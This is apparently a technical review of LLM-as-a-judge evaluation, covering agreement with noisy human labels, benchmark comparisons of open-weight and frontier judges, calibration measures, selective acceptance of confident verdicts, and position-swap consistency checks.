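If a judge is right 75 percent of the time, the labels are right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, then both are right in 60 percent of comparisons and both are wrong in 5 percent, so they agree in 65 percent. A perfect judge would agree with the labels only 80 percent of the time. In general, $2A-1=(2q-1)(2r-1)$, where $A$ is the agreement rate, $q$ is the judge's accuracy and $r$ is the labels' accuracy. Labels that are 80 percent accurate therefore shrink every judge's margin over chance to 0.6 of its true size.

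A researcher who knows $r$ can correct for label errors with $q=(A+r-1)/(2r-1)$. This is a special case of the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which medical researchers use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, study the estimator for AI judges, treating the human label as the truth and the judge as the imperfect test. The correction becomes unstable when the labels are poor. At $r=0.6$, it multiplies any error in $A$ by five.

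The assumption that annotators and the judge make errors independently is fragile. If both are swayed by confident prose, they make the same mistakes and agree more often. With the same accuracies of 75 and 80 percent, agreement could be as high as 95 percent if their errors overlap as much as possible, or as low as 55 percent if they never overlap.

A judge can match human labels more often than humans match each other, so human–human agreement is not a ceiling for the judge, though people often treat it as one. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) reports human–human agreement of 64.6 percent on MT-Bench, and one of its methods matched the human labels 75.6 percent of the time. This is possible because the errors of both annotators lower human–human agreement. If two equally good annotators choose between two responses, err independently and agree 64.6 percent of the time,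 each is right about 77 percent of the time, and a perfect judge would match either of them at that rate.

Comparing the judge with a majority vote makes it look better than it is, for a related reason. If three annotators are each right on 80 percent of pairs, any two of them agree on 68 percent, but their majority is right on 90 percent. A judge that is also right on 80 percent matches that majority on 74 percent of pairs, and so looks better than a human. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) found such a gap in favour of its judges and warned against drawing strong conclusions from it. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose estimating how often the judge's label is at least as good as that of a randomly chosen annotator. Their test needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100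 examples. At least one model passed on nine of their ten datasets.

### Fifty open-weight judges

Mukherjee and Sitaram ran the broadest of these comparisons, with 50 open-weight judges on eight benchmarks. The table shows the average across judges, and chance is 0.5 throughout. "Length alone" is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only response length. The last column gives results for a method that uses the judge's internal activations.

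| Benchmark | Length alone | Single order | Order-averaged | Probe on activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.620 | 0.684 | 0.907 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.483 | 0.456 | 0.846 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.77 | 0.690 | 0.815 | 0.879 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.626 | 0.697 | 0.756 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 0.566 | 0.616 | 0.631 |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.516 | 0.545 | 0.548 |
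| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 0.564 | 0.608 | 0.647 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.551 | 0.582 | 0.555 |
| Mean | 0.66 | 0.577 | 0.625 | 0.721 |

Verdicts with these agreement rates are weak labels. If the reference labels were perfect, 1,000 verdicts from a judge at the order-averaged mean of 0.625 would be worth about 63 perfect labels, and 1,000 at the JudgeBench figure of 0.545 would be worth about eight.

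Judges' errors on adversarial LLMBar come from bias rather than noise. The worse answer in each pair is designed to look better, and 72 percent of the judges scored below chance, although the median judge was right 89 percent of the time on the easy part of LLMBar. Averaging over both answer orders lowered the scores further, because position bias had been hiding part of the judges' preference for longer answers.

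Mukherjee and Sitaram then tested whether they could still recover the right answer from inside the judge. They recorded each judge's activations (the numbers its layers compute while processing a pair) and used them to train a *probe*, a small logistic classifier that predicts the human label without changing the judge. On adversarial LLMBar, the probe reached 84.6 percent. But it could have achieved most of that accuracy by learning that shorter answers win on this benchmark, a rule that scores 79.9 percent by itself. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe still reached 68.6 percent, against 50.7 percent for probes trained on shuffled labels. So the activations contain some information about quality that the verdicts lack, but the study doesn't establish whether the judge uses it.

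On benchmarks where response length barely predicts the winner, the probe adds almost nothing. Compared with order-averaging, it gains 0.3 points on JudgeBench and loses 2.7 on HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. It gives no advantage when judges score one response at a time against a rubric, and it needs labels from the same benchmark. A developer who has such labels may do better by training the judge. In a comparison with 256 labels, light fine-tuning raised mean agreement from 55.0 to 72.4 percent, while a simpler version of the probe reached 63.4 percent.

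The study also tested the labels in DPO training. The researchers labelled pools of pairs with the judge's verdicts, with the probe and with the original human ("gold") labels. They then trained small policies on each version and measured their accuracy on held-out gold-labelled pairs. On adversarial LLMBar, a policy with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.463 with verdict labels, 0.787 with probe labels and 0.825 with gold labels. The test set has only 80 pairs, so these scores correspond to 37, 63 and 66 correct pairs. The gap between verdict and probe labels is too large to be due to chance, but the three-pair gap between probe and gold labels is too small to distinguish them. A policy twice the size scored 0.625, 0.775 and 0.863 respectively. On RewardBench 2, probe labels improved accuracy by one to three points, but a rerun of one setting showed no improvement.

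A more basic problem with this test is that a policy could have produced much the same results by learning little except a rule about length. The gold-trained policies scored 0.83 to 0.86 on LLMBar and 0.96 on RewardBench 2, while length alone scores 0.80 and 0.96. The 0.96 may also depend on how the study formed its pairs. Nandakishore found that the longer response won only 41.8 percent of RewardBench 2 pairs, so always choosing the shorter response would score about 58 percent. The test also measures accuracy on existing pairs, not the quality of what the policies write.

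### Current frontier judges

None of the 50 judges is a frontier model, and the smallest has 0.36 billion parameters. The best current judges do far better than this panel when one answer is objectively right. On JudgeBench, where the panel averaged 54.5 percent, *Reliability without Validity* reports raw agreement of 96.4 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro (kappa 0.841) and 95.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 (kappa 0.875). GPT-4o, a frontier model of 2024, has a kappa of 0.309 on the same benchmark.

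On open-ended work, frontier judges match people only about two thirds of the time. *DSArena* (2026) collected votes from users who compared two AI-written data analyses of their own task. On 500 of these pairs, GPT-5.6 Luna matched the user's vote 66.2 percent of the time, MiMo V2.6 Pro 66.6 percent and Claude Sonnet 5.5 67.2 percent. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar average of 66.5 percent for 21 judges of very different sizes on pairs from 17 public sources.

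It's hard to infer a judge's accuracy from how often it agrees with voters, because voters also make mistakes. If voters pick the better response 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent of the judge's, 67 percent agreement implies that the judge is right 78 percent of the time. If voters are right 70 percent of the time, the same agreement implies that the judge is right 93 percent of the time.

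Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, compared three low-cost AI judges with votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two anonymous answers. On the 2,351 comparisons where all three judges named a winner, they all contradicted the voter 15.8 percent of the time. If their disagreements with the voter had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5 percent. The judges may share a bias, or the voter may have chosen the worse answer, in which case every competent judge would disagree with the vote. One vote per comparison isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

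Voter noise probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement between judges and voters. Arena, the company that runs the site, trained a reward model on its votes and reports that the model predicts human preferences 8 to 10 percent more accurately than frontier judges such as GPT-5, so the votes must contain patterns that those judges missed.

But matching those regularities doesn't necessarily make a judge more correct. DSArena's users liked reports with more figures. In 37 comparisons, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 40.5 percent of these cases, while the judges chose it in 68 to 78 percent. The judges themselves decided which report was more correct, so this isn't independent proof that they were right. It does suggest that users and judges disagree partly because they weigh figures and correctness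 differently.

Cao and colleagues found more direct evidence of this by asking judges to compare responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9 percent of the attribute comparisons, but on only 64.2 percent of those about factual accuracy. Refitting the attribute weights to each source's labels, without changing the judges, raised agreement on new pairs from 66.5 to 72.0 percent.

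Some published figures for frontier judges are too noisy to use. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) rejected GPT-5.5 as its main judge after the model matched 10 of 20 labels on a set of maths pairs, while GLM-5.1 matched 14. With only 20 pairs, each score has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

### Single pairs and system rankings

Many users of AI judges want a ranking of systems and don't need each verdict to be right. Errors on single pairs can cancel in a system's total, so a judge with low agreement might still rank systems well. Han and Kim tested this with nine systems and 4,000 Arena comparisons. They ran each comparison in both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as ties. They excluded comparisons that humans had called ties, so every tie from a judge lowered its kappa.

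For 23 pairs of systems, voters preferred the same system at least 60 percent of the time. Han and Kim drew random samples of 25, 50 and 100 verdicts for each of these pairs and looked for the smallest size at which at least 95 percent of samples pointed to the voters' favourite. In the table, rank correlation is Kendall's tau, which is 1 when judge and voters order all nine systems identically and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

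| Source of verdicts | Kappa | Rank correlation | Pairs needing 25 | Needing 50 | Needing 100 | Not reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human votes | – | – | 15 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
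| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 16 |

Flash-Lite and Haiku have low kappas but needed fewer verdicts than people did to identify the preferred system. If voters favour a system 60 percent of the time, a sample needs about 65 votes to have a 95 percent chance of showing a majority for it. If a judge favours the same system 75 percent of the time, about eight verdicts are enough.

The other three judges failed on many pairs because their own win rates were too close to one half or on the wrong side of it. When a judge's win rate is on the wrong side, collecting more verdicts makes a wrong result more likely. If a judge favours the voters' choice only 45 percent of the time, the chance that a sample of its verdicts favours that choice overall falls from about 31 percent with 25 verdicts to 16 percent with 100 and 2 percent with 400.

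Some of these errors depend on which company built the system being judged. Opus scored Anthropic's systems 10 percentage points higher than voters did, and ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth of the nine, while voters ranked it seventh. Luna, an OpenAI model, favoured Anthropic's systems by almost 25 points. Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, which may explain its poor performance.

Checking one judge against another helped only when one of them was bad. Haiku and Flash-Lite each agreed with the voters on 22 of the 23 pairs and made the same error on the other, so requiring them to agree didn't improve accuracy. Requiring agreement with Luna removed most of Luna's errors but produced a conclusion for only eight pairs.

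When a judge has low agreement with human choices, its errors don't always cancel out in the ranking, and which pairs they fall on matters as much as how many there are. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) simulated judges that all matched the human choice on 60 percent of pairs. The more a judge's errors fell on pairs with a wide quality gap, the worse its ranking became. In the Bradley–Terry model, flipping the verdict on a pair with reward difference $\Delta$ changes the log-likelihood by $|\Delta|$, so an error on a near-tie has almost no effect on the ranking. Brocai and Becker therefore advise choosing judges mainly by how they handle wide gaps. This is sensible for leaderboards, but a judge chosen that way could be poor at the close pairs that a single policy is likely to produce.

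### Pairs that differ by design

Agreement on these benchmarks may not carry over to pairs of responses sampled from a single policy. Of the 135,619 distinct Arena comparisons that Han and Kim started from, only ten paired two responses from the same system, and their filters removed all ten. They later dropped the 27 percent of votes that declared a tie or called both answers bad. Both steps are reasonable in a study of rankings, but a voter might call two samples from one policy a tie. LLMBar and JudgeBench don't fill this gap, because their builders chose pairs in which one answer is clearly wrong or deceptively polished.

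Benchmarks that compare different models' responses could also understate how reliable judges are in training. Arena (2026) reports that judges prefer their own responses 70 percent more often than humans prefer them. This bias lowers agreement with the labelled winners when a judge compares its own response with another model's, but it should largely cancel when both responses come from one policy.

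A judge's score can also depend on which model wrote the pairs. In *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark of synthetic conversations, GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh place among 21 judges when Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the conversations, and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 judges kept almost the same order. When AI feedback is used in training, the policy writes the responses being judged, and its writing changes as training goes on.

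## Whether judge probabilities match how often judges are right

The *confidence* of a verdict is the probability the judge gives to the response it picks, so with two responses it lies between 0.5 and 1. A judge is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70 percent of its verdicts at 0.7 confidence are right. Soft labels and the uncertain band rely on calibration because both treat the judge's probability as a measure of how often it is right. Agreement doesn't measure calibration, since it counts a verdict at 0.51 the same as one at 0.99.

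### Five measures on ten verdicts

Suppose a judge gives four verdicts with a confidence of 0.6 and six with a confidence of 0.9. According to the labels, two of the verdicts at 0.6 and four of the verdicts at 0.9 are right.

A *reliability diagram* sorts verdicts into bins by confidence and plots the share that are right in each bin against the bin's average confidence. A calibrated judge's points lie on the diagonal. This judge's points, (0.6, 0.50) and (0.9, 0.67), are both below it, so the judge looks overconfident. A plain reliability diagram doesn't show how uncertain each point is. With four verdicts in a bin, the share that are right has a standard error of about 0.25.

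*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the verdicts:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\big| = 0.4\times0.10+0.6\times0.233=0.18$$

ECE doesn't measure whether a judge assigns higher probabilities to its correct verdicts than to its wrong ones. A judge that put 0.6 on all ten verdicts would have an ECE of zero, since six of the ten are right. Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel within a bin. If verdicts at 0.7 are right 90 percent of the time on short responses and 50 percent on long ones, a bin with equal numbers of each adds nothing to the ECE. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats known judge biases, such as overconfidence in answers from the judge's own model family, as this kind of hidden miscalibration and proposes a correction that calibrates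 many groups at once.

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\frac{2(0.4)^2+2(0.6)^2+4(0.1)^2+2(0.9)^2}{10}=0.27$$

A lower Brier score is better, and these confidences score worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always reporting 0.5. Replacing the reported confidences of 0.6 and 0.9 with the shares the judge actually got right, 0.50 and 0.67, would lower the score only to 0.233. The remaining 0.233 depends on how hard the pairs are and how well the judge separates them, so Brier scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare.

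*Log loss* is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the judge gave to the outcome that occurred. Here it is 0.79, compared with 0.69 for always reporting 0.5. The two wrong verdicts at 0.9 account for more than half of the loss. One wrong verdict at a confidence of exactly 1 would make the loss infinite, so researchers usually cap it. Even so, a few confident mistakes or mislabelled pairs can dominate the score.

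*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The example has 24 such pairs. The right verdict has higher confidence in 8 of them and equal confidence in 12, so the AUROC is (8 + 6)/24, or 0.58. A value of 0.5 means confidence doesn't help find the errors.

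AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Raising confidences of 0.6 to 0.96 and 0.9 to 0.99 would leave it at 0.58 but make the judge far too confident. A judge can therefore be badly calibrated even if it tends to give its correct verdicts higher confidence than its wrong ones.

A judge's stated confidence can also be about right on average without helping to identify its errors. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), a paper on when to accept a judge's verdict, compared ways of getting a confidence from the open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B. On pairs from Chatbot Arena, the confidence that the model stated as a number had an ECE of 0.073 but an AUROC of 0.47, where 0.5 is chance. The order-averaged token probability had a worse ECE, 0.112, but a better AUROC, 0.74.

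### What miscalibration does to the uncertain band

In a more detailed version of the earlier 1,000-pair example, the judge is right on 52 percent of 100 pairs, 56 percent of another 300 and 85 percent of the remaining 600, which again gives 73 percent overall. Three judges could pick the same winners and differ only in the probabilities they report. The first is calibrated, the second multiplies the calibrated log-odds by four, and the third divides them by five. All three have the same accuracy and the same AUROC.

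| Judge | Confidence on the 100, 300 and 600 pairs | Pairs in the band | Right inside | Right outside | Value after dropping the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.52, 0.56, 0.85 | 400 | 55% | 85% | 294 |
| Overconfident | 0.58, 0.72, 0.999 | 100 | 52% | 75% | 231 |
| Underconfident | 0.50, 0.51, 0.59 | 1,000 | 73% | – | 0 |

The last column gives the equivalent number of perfect labels when all remaining pairs are weighted equally. Keeping all 1,000 pairs is equivalent to having 212 perfect labels. The overconfident judge has only 100 pairs in the band, so counting them would suggest that 10 percent of its labels are weak, but another 300 labels outside the band are barely better than chance. The underconfident judge has every pair in the band, including 600 sound labels that a filter would discard.

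The share of pairs in the band is a poor guide to the share of weak labels until someone has checked the judge's calibration on similar pairs. In this example, a wider band would compensate for the judge's overconfidence, which hasn't changed how it ranks the pairs, but finding the right width requires labelled pairs.

AI judges are often overconfident. Badshah and colleagues accepted every verdict that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, gave with a token probability above 0.9. On MT-Bench, this accepted 91 percent of the verdicts, and a quarter of those were wrong. At most 9 percent of all the verdicts could have had a probability near 0.5.

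In other cases, low confidence does identify unreliable labels. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested JEV, a commercial judge from TypeSafe that returns a probability for each option and no text. They pooled 4,850 judgments, some comparing pairs of responses and others assessing whether a single answer matched the evidence. The 214 verdicts with confidence below 0.6 were right 55 percent of the time, about as often as expected from their confidence scores.

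The same judge did poorly at detecting made-up content in open-ended answers when it had no reference text. It was right on 53.5 percent of 200 answers, with a mean confidence of 0.91 and an AUROC of 0.498. GPT-5.4 did little better, with 56 percent right and a mean confidence of 0.96. Nearly all of these labels were close to worthless, and very few could have been in the band.

### Can a correction fix it?

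The usual fix is *temperature scaling*, which divides the judge's log-odds by one number, the temperature, chosen to minimise log loss on labelled examples. A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities toward 0.5, and one below 1 moves them away from it. The overconfident judge in the table needs a temperature of 4. Scaling doesn't change the order of the confidences, so it can't improve AUROC.

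A temperature that works on one kind of pair may hurt on another. Li, Miao and colleagues fitted temperatures for JEV on a small pilot set, getting 0.65 for RewardBench, 2.15 for JudgeBench and 4.45 for the evidence task. On new items, scaling cut the log loss from 0.496 to 0.304 on the evidence task but raised it from 0.449 to 0.475 on JudgeBench and from 0.192 to 0.216 on RewardBench. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) had more success with a similar one-number correction to judges' scores, fitted separately for each combination of judge and dataset. It reports approximate calibration against human choices for most combinations.

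Asking a judge directly for the probability that response A beats response B can give a better-calibrated answer than reading its token probabilities. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found an average calibration error of 0.12 for the direct question and 0.27 for token probabilities. Many current models don't return token probabilities, so asking directly is the only option. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, notes that Claude models have never returned them and that Gemini stopped doing so with version 3.1 Pro.

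Hsiao also used the prompt to warn the judge that it had been overconfident and to make it argue both sides before deciding. With both changes, Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error on factual-consistency tasks fell from 8.9 to 3.8 percent. These judges scored one text at a time, so the improvement may not carry over to judges that compare two texts.

### Training a judge to match a population

Measuring calibration requires defining "right" for cases where people disagree. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the target as the share of a population that prefers a response. If 80 percent of annotators would choose B, the judge should report a probability of 0.8 for B.

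A population-matched judge must learn how annotators split, which is a different task from predicting the winner. A judge trained to name the majority choice should pick B whether the split is 80–20 or 99–1, so it gains nothing by distinguishing them. The population-matched judge's 0.8 estimates the share of annotators who prefer B, not the probability that B is the better answer. If most annotators mistakenly prefer the dangerous answer in the drug-dose example, a judge that matches them perfectly will favour it too.

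The training method needs only one vote per pair. The judge reports a probability $p$ for B, the vote $y$ is 1 for B and 0 for A, and the reward is $1-(p-y)^2$, which is 1 minus the Brier penalty. If a share $p^*$ of the population prefers B, the expected penalty is

$$p^*(1-p)^2+(1-p^*)\,p^2$$

The derivative of the expected squared error with respect to $p$ is $2(p-p^*)$, so the best report is exactly $p^*$. With an 80–20 split, reporting 0.8 earns an average reward of 0.84, while reporting 1 earns 0.80. A logarithmic reward has the same optimum, except where extreme probabilities are clipped, but it penalizes confident errors much more and gave worse results.

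The table compares two small judges before and after the team trained them with GRPO on 50,000 pairs. "Distance to vote shares" is the mean squared error against the population split.

| Judge | Source of the probability | ECE | Distance to vote shares | Agreement with majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Token probability | 0.129 | 0.116 | 80.7% |
| | Token probability, temperature-scaled | 0.083 | 0.084 | 80.7% |
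| | Stated after reasoning | 0.087 | 0.107 | 78.9% |
| | Stated, after Brier training | 0.088 | 0.076 | 87.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Token probability | 0.210 | 0.178 | 73.8% |
| | Token probability, temperature-scaled | 0.153 | 0.117 | 74.0% |
| | Stated after reasoning | 0.169 | 0.157 | 72.4% |
| | Stated, after Brier training | 0.102 | 0.089 | 85.8% |

Training improved Qwen on every measure. Gemma's ECE after training was no better than with temperature scaling, or than when the untrained model reasoned first, but its accuracy was higher and its probabilities were closer to the vote shares. Training also made the verdicts less dependent on the order of the responses. Qwen picked the same response in both orders 90 percent of the time, up from 65 percent with token probabilities.

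The main weakness is that the votes came from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answering under randomly chosen personas. The evaluation target for each pair came from ten votes, so it has a standard error of up to 0.16. The team also checked the trained Gemma judge against people on PandaLM, a set of 1,000 comparisons with three human annotators each. It matched the human majority 73 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for GPT-4. This tests agreement with the majority, but it doesn't establish that the judge's probabilities match how people split.

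### Disagreement among experts and ignorance in the judge

In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) tried to separate genuine disagreement, as on the bread pair, from ignorance, as on the drug pair. The method is a small statistical model that combines the judge's prediction with any expert labels already available.

The model treats the prediction as if it were worth some number of labels, which it calls trust. It then splits the total uncertainty about the next label:

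$$H(m)=\mathbb E[H(p)]+I(y;p)$$

Here $p$ is the unknown share of experts who prefer A, $m$ is the model's estimate of that share, $H$ is the entropy and $y$ is the next expert label. The term $\mathbb E[H(p)]$ is the expected disagreement among experts, which more labelling cannot remove. The term $I(y;p)$ measures ignorance about $p$ by how much the next label would reveal about it.

Suppose the judge reports 0.5 for both pairs and each prediction counts as two labels. The drug pair has no expert labels, while the bread pair has 18, split nine to nine. Both pairs have one bit of total uncertainty and are in the middle of the uncertain band, but ignorance accounts for 0.28 bits of the drug pair's uncertainty and only 0.04 bits of the bread pair's.

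Lail tested the split against known probabilities by giving GPT-5.6 Terra descriptions of 500 weighted three-sided dice and asking it to predict 100 rolls of each. The descriptions ranged from no information, to only the fact that the die was weighted, to almost complete information. The judge also gave a confidence score from 0 to 100. Its error, which can range from 0 to 2, is the sum of the absolute differences between each face's predicted and true probabilities.

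| Description of the die | Judge's error | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| Weak | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| Directional | 0.34 or 0.41 | 59.1 |
| Strong | 0.007 | 14.8 |

The judge reported the most confidence when it had no description of the die, and little confidence in predictions that were almost perfect. It may have been certain that an even split is the best guess without a description, but that doesn't explain its confidence of 15 for the strong descriptions. Across all the dice, higher confidence went with slightly larger errors (rank correlation 0.22).

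The statistical model did much better. Its estimate of ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the judge's true error and 0.08 with the true randomness of the die, which stood in for expert disagreement. Its estimate of disagreement had a correlation of −0.12 with the error and 0.45 with the randomness. But Lail gave the model the kind of description each die had, a very good clue to the judge's ignorance that a developer with ordinary response pairs wouldn't have. Even total uncertainty alone had a correlation of 0.57 with the error.

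Lail then used 3,113 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, where 100 people had each decided whether one sentence follows from the other. The task was to choose the 10% of pairs where new human labels would reduce error the most. Choosing by ignorance removed 15.0 units of error. Choosing by total uncertainty removed 8.2, about the same as the 8.3 removed by choosing at random. Choosing the pairs with the fewest existing labels removed 14.3, statistically indistinguishable from the full method.

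This result counts against using an uncertain band to decide which pairs need human labels, since picking the pairs nearest 0.5 is the same as ranking by total uncertainty. But it comes from one judge on one sentence task, and the judge seemed about equally unfamiliar with every item. Hsiao's results with other prompts also suggest that stated confidence isn't always as misleading as it was on the dice.

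### Accepting only the confident verdicts

A developer may not need the probabilities to be accurate. If verdicts with higher probabilities are generally right more often, the developer can use labelled pairs to choose a threshold for accepting verdicts and set aside those below it.

SCOPE lets the user choose a maximum error rate for accepted verdicts. It scores each pair by $s$, the binary entropy (in natural logarithms) of the judge's probability averaged over both orders. The score peaks at 0.693 when that probability is 0.5, so verdicts that depend mostly on position also score high. SCOPE accepts only pairs with scores up to a limit set from data, which excludes a band of probabilities around 0.5. A limit of 0.673, for instance, excludes probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6.

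For a 10 percent target, the method looks for the loosest limit at which the accepted calibration pairs satisfy

$$\text{errors}-0.1\times\text{accepted}\le-1$$

For a target error rate of 10 percent, up to 49 of 500 accepted verdicts may be wrong. This is one fewer than the 50 that 10 percent would allow, which leaves a margin for the next, unseen pair. Without this margin, a limit tuned to hit 10 percent on the calibration pairs produced 12.4 percent errors for one judge on new MT-Bench pairs.

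JEV-as-a-Judge sends the verdicts it doesn't accept to a stronger judge, GPT-6 Astra. Li, Miao and colleagues tried a fixed list of confidence thresholds on 96 labelled pairs and chose the lowest one that kept the combined system within two percentage points of GPT-6's accuracy. That threshold was 0.9, with confidence averaged over both orders.

| Method and judge | Benchmark | Errors, all verdicts | Errors, accepted verdicts | Not accepted |
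|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOPE, Qwen2.5-7B | MT-Bench | 26.2% | 9.7% | 75.4% |
| SCOPE, Llama-3.1-70B | MT-Bench | 23.3% | 9.8% | 45.7% |
| SCOPE, Qwen2.5-32B | RewardBench | 10.6% | 9.8% | 1.7% |
| SCOPE, Qwen2.5-14B | JudgeBench | 39.6% | 5.9% | 88.6% |
| JEV at 0.9 | RewardBench | about 7% | 1.8% | 24.7% |
| JEV at 0.9 | JudgeBench | about 18% | 5.7% | 64.9% |

SCOPE met its 10 percent error target on every benchmark, but sometimes by leaving almost everything undecided, because an error limit can't give a weak judge information it lacks. On JudgeBench, Qwen2.5-7B kept only 2.3 percent of its verdicts.

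On 1,610 held-out pairs, the JEV system passed 31.5 percent to GPT-6 and was right on 93.4 percent overall. GPT-6 alone was right on 92.5 percent and cost more than twice as much. In a later live test on two harder sets, the team chose new thresholds from 100 labelled pairs each, using a stricter rule that allowed for sampling error. The thresholds rose to 0.95 and 0.99, and 74 percent of 570 pairs went to GPT-6. The combined system and GPT-6 alone were each right on 90.2 percent, compared with 76.1 percent for JEV alone. Most of these pairs contained a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, so they resemble policy-generated pairs more than RewardBench does, except that a checker had ensured one answer was clearly better.

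A second judge can't correct mistakes that it shares with the first. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 single-order errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges shared many more errors when they graded answers against written criteria. On one set of JEV's confident errors, three other judges repeated the wrong answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with about 10 expected if the judges erred independently. A system that accepts the first judge's confident verdicts also never sends those errors to the second judge.

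### When the policy changes

SCOPE's guarantee assumes that the calibration pairs and the new pair are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, as when all are drawn at random from one fixed pool. The guarantee holds on average over such draws, so accepted verdicts on one topic could be wrong far more than 10 percent of the time.

Even exchangeability isn't quite enough, because the method picks its limit after looking at the calibration labels and the proof doesn't account for that choice. If a judge is wrong 11 percent of the time whatever its entropy score, there is a 31 percent chance that its ten lowest-entropy calibration verdicts are all right. That is enough for the method to start accepting verdicts, and 11 percent of those will be wrong. In the experiments, average error stayed below the target, so this gap in the proof may matter little when the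 score ranks errors well.

A changing policy is a bigger problem. In online training, calibration pairs from last week's policy and new pairs from today's come from different distributions. The shift is also systematic, because training raises the probability of whatever the judge rewards, including the features that make it confidently wrong.

JEV's results on RM-Bench, which varies how elaborately answers are written, suggest how large the effect could be. Among pairs with a confidence of at least 0.9, JEV was wrong on 1.5 percent when the better answer was more elaborate and on 7.9 percent when the worse answer was. If a policy learned to write weak answers more elaborately, and the second kind of pair grew from a tenth to nine tenths of those accepted at the same 0.9 threshold, the error rate would rise from 2.1 to 7.3 percent. The judge's reported confidence would not reveal the increase.

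A developer can label fresh pairs from the current policy and set the limit again, but the new limit covers only that policy. Setting it also takes a fair number of labels when the pairs are hard. At a 10 percent target, SCOPE needs at least ten accepted calibration verdicts with no errors. If the judge accepts 11 percent of pairs, as Qwen2.5-14B did on JudgeBench, each new calibration needs at least about 90 labelled pairs.

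## Whether judges repeat their verdicts

Recalibrating a judge takes new labelled pairs each time the policy changes, but checking its verdicts for contradictions takes no labels. A developer can swap the order of the two responses, repeat the question, reword the criteria, or compare several responses and look for cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

A contradiction proves that there is an error without showing which verdict is wrong. Suppose one response in each pair really is better. When the responses swap places, the judge changes its choice on a share $R$ of pairs, and on a share $W$ it picks the worse response in both orders. Exactly one of the two verdicts on each reversed pair is wrong, so the error rate of a single verdict is

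$$e = \frac{R}{2} + W$$

The swap test measures $R$ but gives no information about $W$, so a perfectly consistent judge can still be wrong.

### Asking again and swapping the order

Suppose a judge gives response A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.1 when it comes second. Both verdicts look confident, but the average across the two orders is 0.5, the same as for a judge that gives A 0.5 in both positions. The table compares these two judges with one that has a real preference for A, assuming that each verdict is a random draw from the judge's probabilities.

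| Judge | A shown first | A shown second | Average | Choice changes when asked again | Choice changes after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows position | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 18% | 82% |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Prefers A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 18% | 18% |

Asking again measures noise, but only swapping the order of the responses can distinguish the judge that follows position from the one that prefers A. The difference matters most in a pipeline that asks once. At the start of training, the position-following judge's soft label of 0.9 pushes the policy with a strength of 0.4 towards whichever response came first, while the undecided judge's 0.5 doesn't push it at all. Averaging over both orders gives both judges a label of 0.5, so neither pushes the policy. SCOPE, which uses the same average, would set both pairs aside.

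Averaging probabilities can also hide a real preference. The judge mentioned earlier gave A a probability of 0.97 in first position and 0.09 in second, for an average of 0.53. If position bias adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of whichever answer comes first, averaging the log-odds cancels the bias and gives a probability of 0.64, which is outside the uncertain band.

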